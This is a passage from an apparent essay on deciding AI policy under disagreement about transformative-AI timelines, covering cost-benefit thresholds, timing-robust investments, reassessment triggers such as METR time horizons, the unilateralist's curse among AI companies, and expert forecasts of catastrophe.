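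A forecaster can reserve 5% or 10% for the possibility that neither camp is right and the answer is something no one has named yet, and can raise that figure when a result surprises both camps. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may resemble what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a science without a shared paradigm, whose practitioners do not agree on what counts as evidence. A new idea might then lead researchers to replace the question instead of answering it.

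### Decisions while the disagreement lasts

Many decisions don't require an exact weight. Suppose a plan costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of losses if AI reached the target by 2032, but would otherwise achieve nothing. The plan is worth funding if the probability of reaching the target is above 20%, which in the two-view model requires a weight of more than 11% on the scaling view. If the plan cost $600 million, the threshold would be 12%, so even a forecaster who is certain of the sceptical view, which puts the probability at 15%, should support it. At $2 billion the threshold is 40%, and someone who gives the views equal weight should wait for a test result if the plan can wait.

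Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish policies that depend on when transformative AI arrives from those that don't. They recommend investments such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination, which are useful whether it arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different paradigm. Other policies are based on an assumption about timing, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AI is expected soon, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if there is thought to be time.

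The RAND team takes seriously the argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early, but warns that this reasoning could justify almost any amount of spending. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count research that was never done.

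For policies that depend on a date, the team proposes *reassessment triggers*, which are observable events that should make planners revisit their assumptions. Its two examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. If the time horizon that METR reported in November keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks around March 2027, so planners should decide now what success rate and kind of project would count for the first trigger.

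The software trigger is more useful for revising dates than for settling the dispute about methods. By the rough estimates in the previous section, a time horizon of a working month on clean software tasks has a ratio of only 1.2 and would raise the forecast for 2032 from 37.5% to about 40%. A system that matched a new employee's improvement over 12 weeks would have a ratio of 4 and raise it to 51%. Planners who want to know whether current methods suffice should add a trigger of that second kind.

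Sarma and colleagues also caution against tying triggers to a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their significance when a system crosses them. A trigger is more likely to work if it only obliges a named body to review a named policy within, say, 60 days.

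Which evidence to wait for also depends on the policy. The RAND team would base security measures on a model's capabilities before its release, and continue to support research regardless of the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait for measured effects on jobs, but governments need years to set up retraining and benefits, so they have to start setting them up before those effects appear. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be little time to gather evidence and respond, which is a reason to begin with measures that take only months to set up.

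Lasting disagreement is more dangerous when any one party can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues model a group of well-meaning agents who each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if their estimate is positive. Suppose five AI companies are each considering handing most of their research to AI systems. Doing so would be harmful, but each company has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. Each company can reduce this risk by estimating the step's value on the assumption that all the others have decided against it.

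People who disagree about timing may still want many of the same precautions. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says participants in the 2023 collaboration also forecast whether AI would, within the next 1,000 years, cause human extinction or at least halve the population while greatly reducing human wellbeing. The concerned group gave this a 40% chance and the risk sceptics 30%, although their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 had differed by a factor of more than 200. Rodriguez inferred that both groups had reason to work on safety and misuse, even if one saw less urgency.
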